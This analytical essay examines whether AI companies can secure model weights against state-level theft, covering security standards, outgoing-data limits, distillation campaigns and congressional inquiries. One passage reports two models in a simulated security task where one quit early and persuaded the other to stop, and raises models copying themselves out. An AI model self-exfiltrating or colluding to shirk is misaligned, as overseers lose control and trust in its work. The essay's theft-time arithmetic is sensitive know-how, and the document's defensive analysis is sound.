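Companies would add these measures to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company that followed it fully would still need many other protections.

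### What the draft leaves unsolved

Some of the required hardware did not exist when Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to do this itself. Chip makers also designed their protections on the assumption that nobody would physically attack the chip. Security features must be designed into a chip years before the company can buy it, and Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether suitable chips would arrive in time.

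They were also unsure about some of the personnel rules. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may prevent the monitoring they want, and they had not decided how to screen staff who are not US citizens. The draft lets the company's own security chief certify the finished building, and they ask whether that gives any real assurance compared with government inspection.

The threat of tampered training data counts against Ladish's claim that no new science is necessary. An attacker can hide harmful instructions or examples in the data a company collects for training. If the company uses its models to write code and check security, a corrupted model might help someone steal the weights. The draft therefore requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers,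 and that fully addressing the threat needs research breakthroughs. Ladish may still be right about ordinary theft, in which a person breaks in and copies a file.

The draft also doesn't solve how to sell access to a protected model, because its SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart had listed as an open question whether a company at SL5 could keep answering customers' requests at all. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for the copies that serve customers. A company that adopted the task force's draft could protect a model kept for its own research, but it would have to offer customers a different one. That may suit a company close to automating its research, but it would be a very large sacrifice for one that depends on subscriptions.

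### Limiting how much can leave

The specialists' most concrete reason for optimism is the size of the weights. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and is not a security engineer, makes this case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He points out that almost nobody needs to handle the weights directly, even inside an AI company. People send the model questions and receive answers, which are tiny compared with the model. A company could therefore let answers out and still make the weights very hard to steal.

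The time that a theft takes depends on the size of the file, the limit on outgoing data and how far the thief can compress the file:

days to copy = size ÷ (compression × daily limit)

A one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file takes 1,000 days to copy at one gigabyte a day. Compressing it fourfold, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, cuts this to 250 days but reduces the model's quality somewhat. The thief has to run the compression inside the enclave, which is difficult if the chips accept only signed code.

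Even under a strict limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief could take the compressed copy in 250 days, which is not long for an OC5 operation that can last for years. To make that theft take four years, the company would have to lower the limit to about 170 megabytes a day. Extra copies of the weights weaken the defence further. If the same model is stored in five enclaves and each may send out a gigabyte a day, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth from each and finish in 50 days.

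Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft and the attacker controls the software. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it. At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of one gigabyte a day would allow about 250 million tokens, or 250,000 for each of 1,000 researchers. That is plenty for reading answers, but may be too little if AI agents are doing the research and exchanging long documents with machines outside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results.

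A popular public service needs a much higher limit. If it sends out a terabyte of answers a day, a thief who could disguise the compressed weights as answers would need 25 days to steal them using only one percent of that traffic. The company could check whether outgoing answers are what the model would have produced, as the inference-verification scheme proposed in 2025 is meant to do. But its protection would then depend on how well the check works as well as on the limit.

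A limit on outgoing data helps against an attacker who breaks in over the network and has to send the weights out the same way. It does not stop an employee who carries storage out of the building, or a thief who steals encrypted drives being moved between sites and also obtains the key. A supplier who tampered with the limiting device before delivery could defeat it completely. The limit does little to protect research methods and nothing to prevent distillation. It also does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur needs to get something into the system but does not need to send a large file out.

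Brundage knew that securing the weights alone would leave much exposed, but he thought protecting most research methods would cost too much and wanted the effort to go into the weights of the most capable models. His plan included armed guards at the data centre, approval by several people for any transfer, and chips that would prevent even someone standing next to them from extracting the weights. His stated aim was to make theft much more expensive than training a similar model. That is a lower standard than stopping every theft, and it may not deter a state that lacks the AI chips to train its own model.

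### A file that has to be used

In *The AI Security Landscape*, a joint talk in early 2025, Nevo and Dan Lahav of Irregular, who co-wrote RAND's study, said AI companies are harder to defend than most secret facilities. A weapons programme can be run in an isolated place, they said, while a start-up has to make its product available to the whole world over the internet. The best-defended organisations had failed under easier conditions. Someone had leaked the NSA's own hacking tools more than once, and state hackers had repeatedly got into Microsoft.

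The companies also depend on far more software and equipment than they can check. Ladish listed employees' computers, email, shared documents, training machines, code repositories and customer services, each of which relies on code that outsiders wrote. Nevo wrote that a leading company's code may run to billions of lines. In the joint talk he added that China requires anyone with operations there to report newly found software flaws quickly to the government, which passes them to its hackers. China can therefore know of more flaws than any one organisation could find. Thiergart proposed radically simplifying AI companies' systems, but said that how to do this for the software that trains models was still an open research problem.

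Attackers can also exploit employees, including those who don't accept bribes. Nevo said that anyone could buy a $180 USB cable that takes over the computer it is plugged into. The cable also contains a radio, so it can give an attacker control of a machine with no network connection. Employees who would never use a stray memory stick may use a cable without suspecting it. A company can ban outside equipment, but the ban works only if every employee and contractor obeys it for years.

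In *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a December 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, two participants argued over how much protection was reasonable to expect. One wanted SL5 by the time AI had made AI research ten times faster, and expected "a huge scramble" to get there. This participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years, even if the operation was among China's three most important cyber attacks of the year.

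The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that nothing is fully state-proof. This critic first took the definition to mean one of the Chinese state's top three priorities of any kind, and ruled out 80 percent protection against that. After learning that it meant an operation at about RAND's OC5, the critic still did not think it reasonable to expect anyone to protect "a file that's in use" for two years. The critic said that RAND had left out many ordinary spying techniques and that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier controls it recommended. In the critic's experience, organisations that asked for very high security refused to do what it required, adopted something much weaker and then treated the two as equivalent.

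The critic gave no examples that others could check and wrote under a pseudonym, so nobody can verify their experience. But the prediction about companies' behaviour is plausible and does not depend on any technical limit. OpenAI accepted some delay over Astra, but no company has yet accepted anything like the working conditions in the SL5 draft.

A target of 80 to 90 percent is also very hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that an OC5 operation has no more than a 20 percent chance of success, a company would need to withstand 14 attacks in a row by a government team using the full skill of such an operation, because 0.8^14 is about 4 percent. For a 10 percent chance, it would need to withstand 29. Nevo proposed that the NSA and other agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, and at that rate 29 attacks would take more than seven years. The calculation also assumes that each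 exercise is as good as a real operation and that the defences stay the same throughout. A company therefore could not prove within a few years that it had reached the forum's definition of state-proof, but the tests would still be worth running because each successful attack would reveal a weakness.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known security writer, sometimes urges caution in this field. 80,000 Hours included him in its collection of expert views on why connecting everything to the internet is bad and why risk never falls to zero. The extracts, from an early episode of its podcast, concern computer security in general, not whether an AI company can protect its weights. The objection to internet connections does apply to weights, however, and others have made it directly. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports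 that some experts think today's commercial products and practices cannot defend any connected system against states, which leaves open what purpose-built defences could do.

### Precedents

Brundage answered the list of failures with two successes. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although many people would like to, and governments have prevented this while keeping the weapons ready for use. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect secret keys that billions of people rely on and that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

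Neither case is very similar to protecting model weights. The owner of nuclear warheads can count them and notice that one is missing, but a thief can copy weights without removing anything. Weights are therefore more like the design of a bomb. Soviet agents obtained the design of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945 from the Manhattan Project, which Ladish mentioned as an example of the secrecy AI companies lack. Website keys are also information that can be copied, but, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, their owners can keep the most important ones offline.

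Brundage replies that good engineering could give weights the same kind of vault, with a narrow and well-understood opening for questions and answers. Weights have one advantage over a key, because a spy can memorise or photograph a key but not a terabyte of weights. He had not seen an argument that such a vault was impossible, and the sceptics have not produced one, but nobody has yet built such a vault for a frontier model.

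The failures are also imperfect precedents. In the best known, the United States and Israel used a program called Stuxnet to damage centrifuges at Natanz, a heavily guarded Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet proves that states can reach machines inside an isolated facility, but the attackers had to get a small program in, while a thief of weights has to get a very large file out. The theft from the US personnel office involved a great deal of data, but the office had nothing like SL5 defences. The record is also biased, because people hear about spectacular thefts and seldom about secrets that stayed secret. Ladish pointed out a bias in the other direction, because leaked NSA documents list many targets whose owners have never reported a break-in.

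The historical evidence supports the sceptics more strongly on unknown methods of attack. The code-breaking technique that the NSA kept secret is one example. Another is reading a computer's data from its electromagnetic signals, a method that the researcher Wim van Eck published in 1985 and that Nevo said several states had been using since the Second World War. The SL5 draft's shielded racks address this method, but no standard can include a specific defence against a method its writers don't know about. A general measure, such as a limit on outgoing data, may still hinder such an attack.

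### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

AI could change the balance between states and companies in either direction. In 2024 Ladish thought AI companies might gain an advantage in defence because they would have powerful new models and understand them better than anyone else. By May 2025 someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Thiergart said people had considered this a fairly high bar. Such a discovery helps whichever side makes it first, since a defender can repair the flaw and an attacker can exploit it.

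Lahav and Nevo also expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. In his 2025 proposal, Nevo wrote that attackers might benefit sooner because they can try a new tool at once on flaws that already exist, whereas defenders often have to test it, get approval and then install it across important systems. He also reported that defenders were adopting AI, with the share of companies using it to manage their cybersecurity growing from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. But his argument about delay mainly concerns repairing the flaws that AI finds, which takes much longer than buying an AI product.

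By 2026 there was little doubt that models could help attackers. Eric Rescorla, an engineer who helped design the encryption used by most websites, stated in his working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks. Astra's break-ins during OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this.

Better attack tools may matter most for organisations below the top of RAND's scale. The strongest states already have many skilled hackers. Intelligence specialists interviewed by Lahav and Nevo said China's government has more than 100,000. Criminal groups have far fewer, so they gain more from a model that can do an expert's work. Nevo expected AI to strengthen weaker attackers in particular. If he is right, a company that now needs SL3 against criminals may soon need something closer to SL4, even if no top-tier state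 is interested in it.

Thiergart also wanted companies to treat their own AI models as possible insider threats, because a model with access to internal systems might copy itself out or act for someone else. Lahav described a small example in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast from October 2025. Two models were working on a simulated security task when one decided that it had done enough and persuaded the other to take a break as well. A company that uses models to guard its weights has to consider that an attacker might persuade them too. The SL5 draft relies on background checks and interviews for human staff, but these don't address that risk. Thiergart and colleagues left measures aimed specifically at disloyal models to a later version.

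## Intelligence and cyber officials, serving and former

People who have worked in intelligence or cyber defence usually know better than company staff what a top-tier state can do. In public they have talked mostly about how much China wants American AI and how skilled its hackers are. Few have said whether a well-defended company could stop those hackers from stealing its weights. The US government's most prominent warnings of 2026 were about distillation, although politicians often called it theft.

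### Chris Inglis on weak defences

Chris Inglis, the former NSA deputy director whom RAND consulted for its 2024 study, published *America's Endangered AI* in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 with Fred Heiding, a security researcher. They called the United States "extremely vulnerable" to foreign attacks on its AI industry and wrote that Silicon Valley had put speed before security. They also thought AI systems were becoming so complex that companies were unlikely to secure them unless the government stepped in.

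They named weights as a particular concern, but their warning was broader. They worried that attackers would corrupt training data, disrupt services that depend on AI, or make national leaders distrust their systems in a crisis. The weak defences they described spanned the whole chain of chips, data centres, software and staff.

Much of Inglis and Heiding's evidence is historical. They cite researchers at Harvard and Berkeley who catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft from 1995 to 2024. For example, Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from the Canadian company Nortel in 2004, and Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer, stole American Superconductor's wind-turbine software in 2011. Inglis and Heiding stress that the United States failed to protect its technology in every one of these cases. That would be true of any catalogue of thefts,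 because it leaves out the attempts that failed. If China made 400 attempts to achieve 300 thefts, it succeeded 75% of the time, but if it made 30,000, it succeeded 1% of the time. The catalogue is good evidence that China keeps trying and often succeeds, but it doesn't show how often well-defended targets prevent theft.

Inglis and Heiding also describe flaws that researchers found in AI systems in 2025. The security company Wiz discovered one that would have let an attacker run malicious code on an Nvidia server and perhaps steal weights. Horizon3.ai found weaknesses in widely used open-source software that could have exposed an organisation's passwords and keys. A team at the University of Toronto showed how to distort the calculations of Nvidia's AI chips, which would damage a model but not give the attacker a copy. Inglis and Heiding knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited these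 flaws before the researchers found them. The flaws support their view that defences were weak, but not the conclusion that strong defences are impossible, because engineers can repair faults like these.

Inglis and Heiding wrote in the article that an attack was "well within the demonstrated capabilities of Beijing's cyber forces". They were describing a particular scenario, in which a spy extracts the weights by sending the model a long series of carefully chosen queries. They called this difficult and named no case in which Chinese hackers had done it. Quoting that sentence as a former NSA leader's verdict on weight theft in general would overstate their claim.

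Their proposed remedies suggest they think better defences are worth building. They want data centres to block unauthorised transfers, and companies to rerun a small sample of their models' answers on isolated machines, where a mismatch could reveal tampering. They also want to prevent any single employee from reaching or removing critical weights, as Anthropic reportedly already does for its most sensitive ones. They would legally require frontier developers to adopt minimum controls on weight storage, training systems and insider access.

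Inglis and Heiding also want companies to report break-ins sooner. They recommend that the United States separate the teams that respond to cyber incidents from the authorities that punish companies, as Singapore and Australia do, so that a company can ask for help without inviting a prosecution. They want Washington to declare that it will treat large-scale theft of AI technology as a strategic attack and respond with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, its own cyber operations.

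Inglis and Heiding say that present defences are inadequate and that the government must help improve them. They don't say whether the improved defences would stop an OC5 operation, or when they could be ready. They acknowledge that control by several people is expensive but don't estimate how much it would slow a developer. Their call for retaliation makes most sense if they expect some thefts to succeed despite better security.

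### What Chinese hackers and spies have done elsewhere

Anne Neuberger, who ran cyber policy at the White House and also advised RAND, has written about attacks on telephone networks rather than AI labs. In *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, posted by Stanford's security research centre CISAC, she described Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers believed to have Chinese government backing got into major US telephone networks and stayed there. They copied conversations and built the ability to track the movements of American intelligence officers and police. Neuberger wrote that the United States "could not adequately defend against" the campaign.

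Salt Typhoon is strong evidence of the attackers' patience and skill, and its victims were large companies with long experience of security. But a telephone company must carry traffic across the whole country, while an AI company can confine its weights to a few systems. The hackers also wanted conversations and records, which are useful in small pieces, whereas a thief of weights needs nearly the whole file. Neuberger's example is therefore weak evidence of whether a company that had isolated its weights and limited outgoing data would also have lost them.

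Officials who want an example of a proven theft from an AI company tend to cite the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The documents he took included details of Google's chips, according to Inglis and Heiding. In April 2026 a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the engineer had used the technology to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). The conviction makes the case much better evidence than most claims about espionage. The case proves that an insider could get research secrets out of Google, whose defences Demis Hassabis had called the best in the corporate world.

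However, the documents were much smaller than a set of weights. If they totalled 100 megabytes, sending them out at a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would take about 17 minutes, compared with almost four months for a one-terabyte model. Officials who cite this case to warn about weight theft are right about recruited employees, but the theft did not test the defences that matter most for a large file.

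Former officials also told a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and needed to put more resources into protection, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). RAND, Thiergart's task force and Inglis all expect companies to need help from the state. If the agencies are already behind, a company could do its own share of the work needed to reach SL5 and still have to wait for the agencies to do theirs.

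### Lisa Einstein's advice and Paul Nakasone's move to OpenAI

Serving officials have mostly given advice. Lisa Einstein, then the senior AI adviser at CISA and another of RAND's experts, said at a public event in Washington that "senior leaders need to make security a top business priority". Her panel urged companies to protect their weights so that adversaries could not skip the expensive work of building a model, according to *AI Experts Urge Security, Model Protection and Global Cooperation* from AFCEA, a professional association for people in military communications and intelligence. Einstein's remark implies that some executives were giving security too little attention, but it doesn't show what she thought they could achieve if they gave it more.

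Paul Nakasone led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until early 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on the company's most important security decisions. When OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment, it listed "sensitive model weights" among the things it had to secure and said it was becoming more resilient to increasingly sophisticated threats.

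In the announcement, Nakasone said that OpenAI's dedication to its mission matched his values and his experience of public service, and that he looked forward to helping make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. He did not say that the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a "huge get" for OpenAI in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) and praised his realism about China.

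Nakasone's appointment gave OpenAI's board someone who knew from experience how a top-tier state attacks. That should improve the board's decisions, and OpenAI would have had little reason to recruit him for this committee if it thought the threat was imaginary. But his experience does not itself fix weaknesses in chips or software. He also now shares responsibility for OpenAI's security, so any praise he gives it is partly a judgement on his own work.

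### The White House memo and the September advisory

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent out a memo about foreign campaigns against American AI companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* describes it as a warning that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using proxy accounts to distill American frontier models on an industrial scale. The entities Kratsios described were obtaining models' answers under false pretences rather than stealing their weights.

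In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave much more detail in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies using it covertly, in breach of the developers' terms, to copy abilities the developers wanted to keep to themselves.

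They explain that American developers restrict access from China, so the Chinese companies send requests through "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen who get around the restrictions and make the requests hard to trace. The companies also use cloud providers and resellers, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The Chinese companies also test the answers they receive for signs that someone has deliberately spoiled them.

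None of these steps requires the weights, and the NSA, CISA and FBI do not allege in their summary of the campaigns that anyone took them. Consistent with this, they advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, quietly give suspected distillers less useful answers, and share information with other companies. These measures would not stop a spy who had got into the enclave from copying the weights.

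Even distillation is hard to recognise. CNN reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, as many as a busy legitimate customer might make. A company has to connect thousands of such accounts to see a campaign. A theft of weights would instead show up, if at all, as unusual activity on the company's internal systems.

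Some of the dates in the advisory seem to conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the general accusation, which several American companies have made independently, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's finer details.

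The campaigns suggest that the six companies do not have Claude's weights, because a company with a copy would have no need to question it millions of times through middlemen. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which could have stolen a model and kept it for its own use. Sharing the weights with commercial companies would make the theft easier to discover. The agencies thought only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, and did not say in their summary that the government had directed it.

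### How distillation came to be called theft

On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China reported in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* that China buys advanced chips and chipmaking equipment legally, smuggles in chips that it may not buy, and extracts abilities from American models through "industrial-scale fraud". The title could mislead readers, because the fraud is again distillation, not the theft of weights. Shortly after the report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the bill in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, a statement about the government's response to distillation.

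"Theft" may be a fair word for what the Chinese companies did, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful when the advisory came out. According to CNN, he threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. A reader who sees "model theft" in the title of a bill may well conclude that China has stolen a model, and therefore that companies cannot protect their weights. No evidence of such a theft has been made public.

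Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, used similar language on 20 November 2026 after investigating why American businesses use Chinese models. In their foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they explained that Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models through proxies and fraudulent accounts, then wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap". None of the report's five main findings is about stolen weights.

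The chairmen did not claim that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had the weights of Mythos Preview, but they reported a finding that might make a reader suspect it. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Zhipu could not simply have signed up to use Mythos Preview, because five months earlier its developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. But there are more ordinary explanations for the new model's ability. The September advisory accuses Zhipu of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and the company also does its own research.

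Zhipu's progress matters more for what a theft would be worth. If a rival can match a dangerous ability in about five months and then publish the weights, even perfect security keeps that ability out of other hands for only about five months. OpenAI predicted in 2024 that the abilities of the best models would eventually spread, and the Zhipu case suggests that this can happen fast, at least in hacking.

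### China's denials

China has rejected the accusations of distillation. In April 2025, after the House Select Committee accused DeepSeek of infiltrating American models, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the committee's claims "groundless" (The Washington Times, 2025). In response to the September 2026 advisory, an embassy spokesperson told CNN that Washington was hyping a "so-called 'distillation' concept" in a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said that China's AI had developed through self-reliance and its strength in science and technology, and that the United States should stop making unfounded accusations.

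These statements deny that Chinese companies copied American models through their outputs. They do not address the theft of weights, because US officials had not publicly accused China of that. A denial of weight theft would not settle much, because Beijing would probably issue one whether or not it had stolen the weights. Alexander Martin noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations, although governments and private researchers in the West have attributed many to it.

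Martin was reporting on an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, which runs much of the country's foreign intelligence. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He feared that such models would make attacks on China's critical infrastructure cheaper and easier, though he did not claim that either had been used against China. His article is unusual evidence of motive because it shows that the head of a leading intelligence service considers particular American models strategically important. He would probably want a copy, if only to prepare defences. The article does not show whether his ministry has tried to get one, or how close it came.

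### Questions from Congress

Officials seldom discuss whether AI companies can protect their model weights, but two senators have asked the companies directly. On 29 April 2026 Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to the chief executives of nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked whether each company could currently "robustly secure model weights and other sensitive insights from PRC threat actors" and, if not, what new techniques or policies it would need.

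"PRC threat actors" does not specify a class of attacker on RAND's scale, so a company could truthfully answer yes if it had a criminal gang in mind and no if it had a top-priority state operation in mind. The senators also asked about weights and research insights in the same question, though the insights are harder to protect.

Much of the rest of the letter is about employees. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) described this as a sign that lawmakers had begun to worry about insiders as well as hackers. Banks and Grassley asked how many people had privileged access to weights, how many Chinese nationals the company employed and how many of those nationals had such access. The total number with access is probably the more useful figure, because Nevo's calculation about leaks depends on it and a foreign service can bribe or blackmail people of any nationality.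 The senators asked about nationality because Chinese intelligence pressures people with family or money in China. That risk is real, but a headcount of Chinese nationals would miss many people with such ties and include many without them.

The senators set a deadline of 26 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published its answer, though they may have replied privately. Axios reported that Congress was also holding classified briefings with leading AI companies.

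Others in Washington were still working out what should happen after a theft. A letter of 14 May, published by Punchbowl News (2026), asked how companies should notify the government if China steals an advanced model's weights, and which incidents the law should require them to report. An August letter on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) asked how well companies' undisclosed models were protected from theft and how difficult it would be for China to steal the most powerful ones. Asking about difficulty is more likely to get a useful answer than asking whether a company is secure, because a company can admit that a theft is possible and still explain what would make it slow or expensive.

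On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about model weights. Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the weights illegally, and for details of the companies' defences. In April he had pressed witnesses about distillation, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026).

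Khanna wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click. He added that no country's security and prosperity had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few companies. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported his remarks in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her report.

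The one click is an exaggeration, because a thief has to get a very large file out and China would still need enough AI chips to make full use of it. Khanna has a stronger point about the dependence on a few companies. Alper also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation, but few thefts of weights are known. She did not conclude that weights are safe, and the public record would not justify that conclusion.

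Khanna's request could be more informative than a yes-or-no question, because a list of failed attempts would help show how well the defences work. But companies can report only the attempts they noticed. A company with poor monitoring might report none and look safer than a competitor that had caught and stopped 50. To interpret the numbers, Khanna would also need to know how each company looks for intruders and how often it detects its own test attacks.

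The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no company appears to have answered Khanna publicly since. He is in the minority party and cannot force them to answer. Grassley has more influence as chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, but he also began with a request.

### What secrecy keeps out of public view

Officials have reasons to say more about attackers than about defences. Their job is to catch spies and track foreign hackers, and they can often describe an old campaign without revealing much about how they discovered it. Few of them have studied how an AI company trains and serves a model. An official who knew of a weakness in a company's defences would be foolish to announce it before the company had fixed it.

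Officials' silence about weight theft is hard to interpret because it could follow a successful theft, a failed attempt or no known attempt at all. If the NSA knew that China had stolen a frontier model, it might say nothing, because an announcement would tell China that the NSA had detected the theft and perhaps how. It might also stay silent if it had watched an operation fail, because the attackers would learn which defence had stopped them.

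The agencies also carry out attacks. The NSA probably knows better than anyone outside government what an OC5 operation would need to defeat a well-defended AI company, because the United States is one of the few countries that can mount such an operation. Explaining this in detail would reveal the NSA's own methods. It can share some of that knowledge with companies privately, and the specialists behind the SL5 draft included people from government, but outsiders then have to trust advice whose basis they can't examine.

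Congress has the same problem. Moolenaar and Garbarino received classified briefings for their November report and attached a classified annex. The annex may contain evidence about stolen weights, or only more detail about the Chinese models the report discusses. Members of Congress who have read it may have good reasons to be more worried than the public evidence justifies, or may have come away reassured, but either way they cannot explain why in public.

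## Think-tank authors, forecasters and investors

Most people outside the companies and the government who write about the theft of weights do so while arguing for another proposal: that the government build secure data centres, that companies release their models openly, or that rival states deter one another. Each proposal depends on a belief about how easily a state can break into an AI company, but few of these writers have gathered their own evidence.

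### Andreessen's nightly download

In March 2024 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, posted that American AI labs were the "security equivalent of swiss cheese". He wrote that he assumed China had penetrated all of them and was downloading their research and code every night. He supported this by comparing the labs' ordinary office security with that of a wartime weapons programme, and suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. This is plausible, but he did not report that anyone had done it.

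Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported that the post came out of an argument mostly about openness. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen replied that if AI was like the atomic bomb, the government should nationalise OpenAI immediately. He then explained that he did not want this and was trying to show that closed development was foolish. He called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

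OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune, which ran Hetzner's article. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, but he was suing the company at the time and owned a competitor, xAI. He also claimed only that theft would be easy, which is much weaker than claiming that it happens every night.

Andreessen had reasons to favour open models. His firm invests in start-ups that can build on them for free, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its Llama models away. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument four months later. If Andreessen was wrong and companies can keep their work from China, secrecy does benefit the United States, and supporters of open models have to point to other benefits, such as more competition.

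In January 2025 Andreessen called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The comparison implies that R1 was a Chinese achievement. If China had been receiving American code every night for the previous year, R1 would be weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can do by themselves. The two remarks don't support each other, but both could be true, because stolen methods might have helped DeepSeek.

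Andreessen's firm, a16z, was still making the argument two years later. In the notes to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an a16z podcast episode with his co-founder, the firm wrote that keeping secrets "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. This is the firm's summary, and Horowitz may have put it more carefully. The number of Chinese employees doesn't show how many of them spy, and the argument is stronger for research methods than for weights.

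### Gladstone AI's anonymous witnesses

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI, has collected the most alarming testimony in this debate, nearly all of it anonymous. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed lab employees for a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) published some of the stories they heard, including one about people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. In another, a lab's security official told an AI worker that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft. Edouard Harris heard this second-hand, from an insider relaying the conversation.

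In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that lab insiders had made a far more serious allegation during the same investigation, which was that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If this is true, the labs' defences had already failed. But Harris and Harris do not identify a lab, a model or a thief, or explain how the insiders knew. One researcher told them about a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on". The word "probably" suggests that this researcher suspected theft but had not seen any.

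The Harrises wrote that later events had justified the insiders' concerns. They cited a Chinese group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, the Google engineer who took trade secrets, Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' cloud data, and break-ins at American broadband providers. None of these incidents is known to have involved a frontier model's weights.

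For the 2025 report, the brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former operatives who had run cyber campaigns for states. In November 2024 they also visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, as a former defence official with extensive counterintelligence experience had told them. According to their sources, when Beijing pressures researchers with family in China, it typically begins by punishing the relatives in small ways.

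The conclusion is therefore an expert judgement, not the result of an investigation of particular spies. The Harrises went further and recommended assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have. They acknowledged that this was an assumption based on how easy such secrets are to steal, and it doesn't extend to weights.

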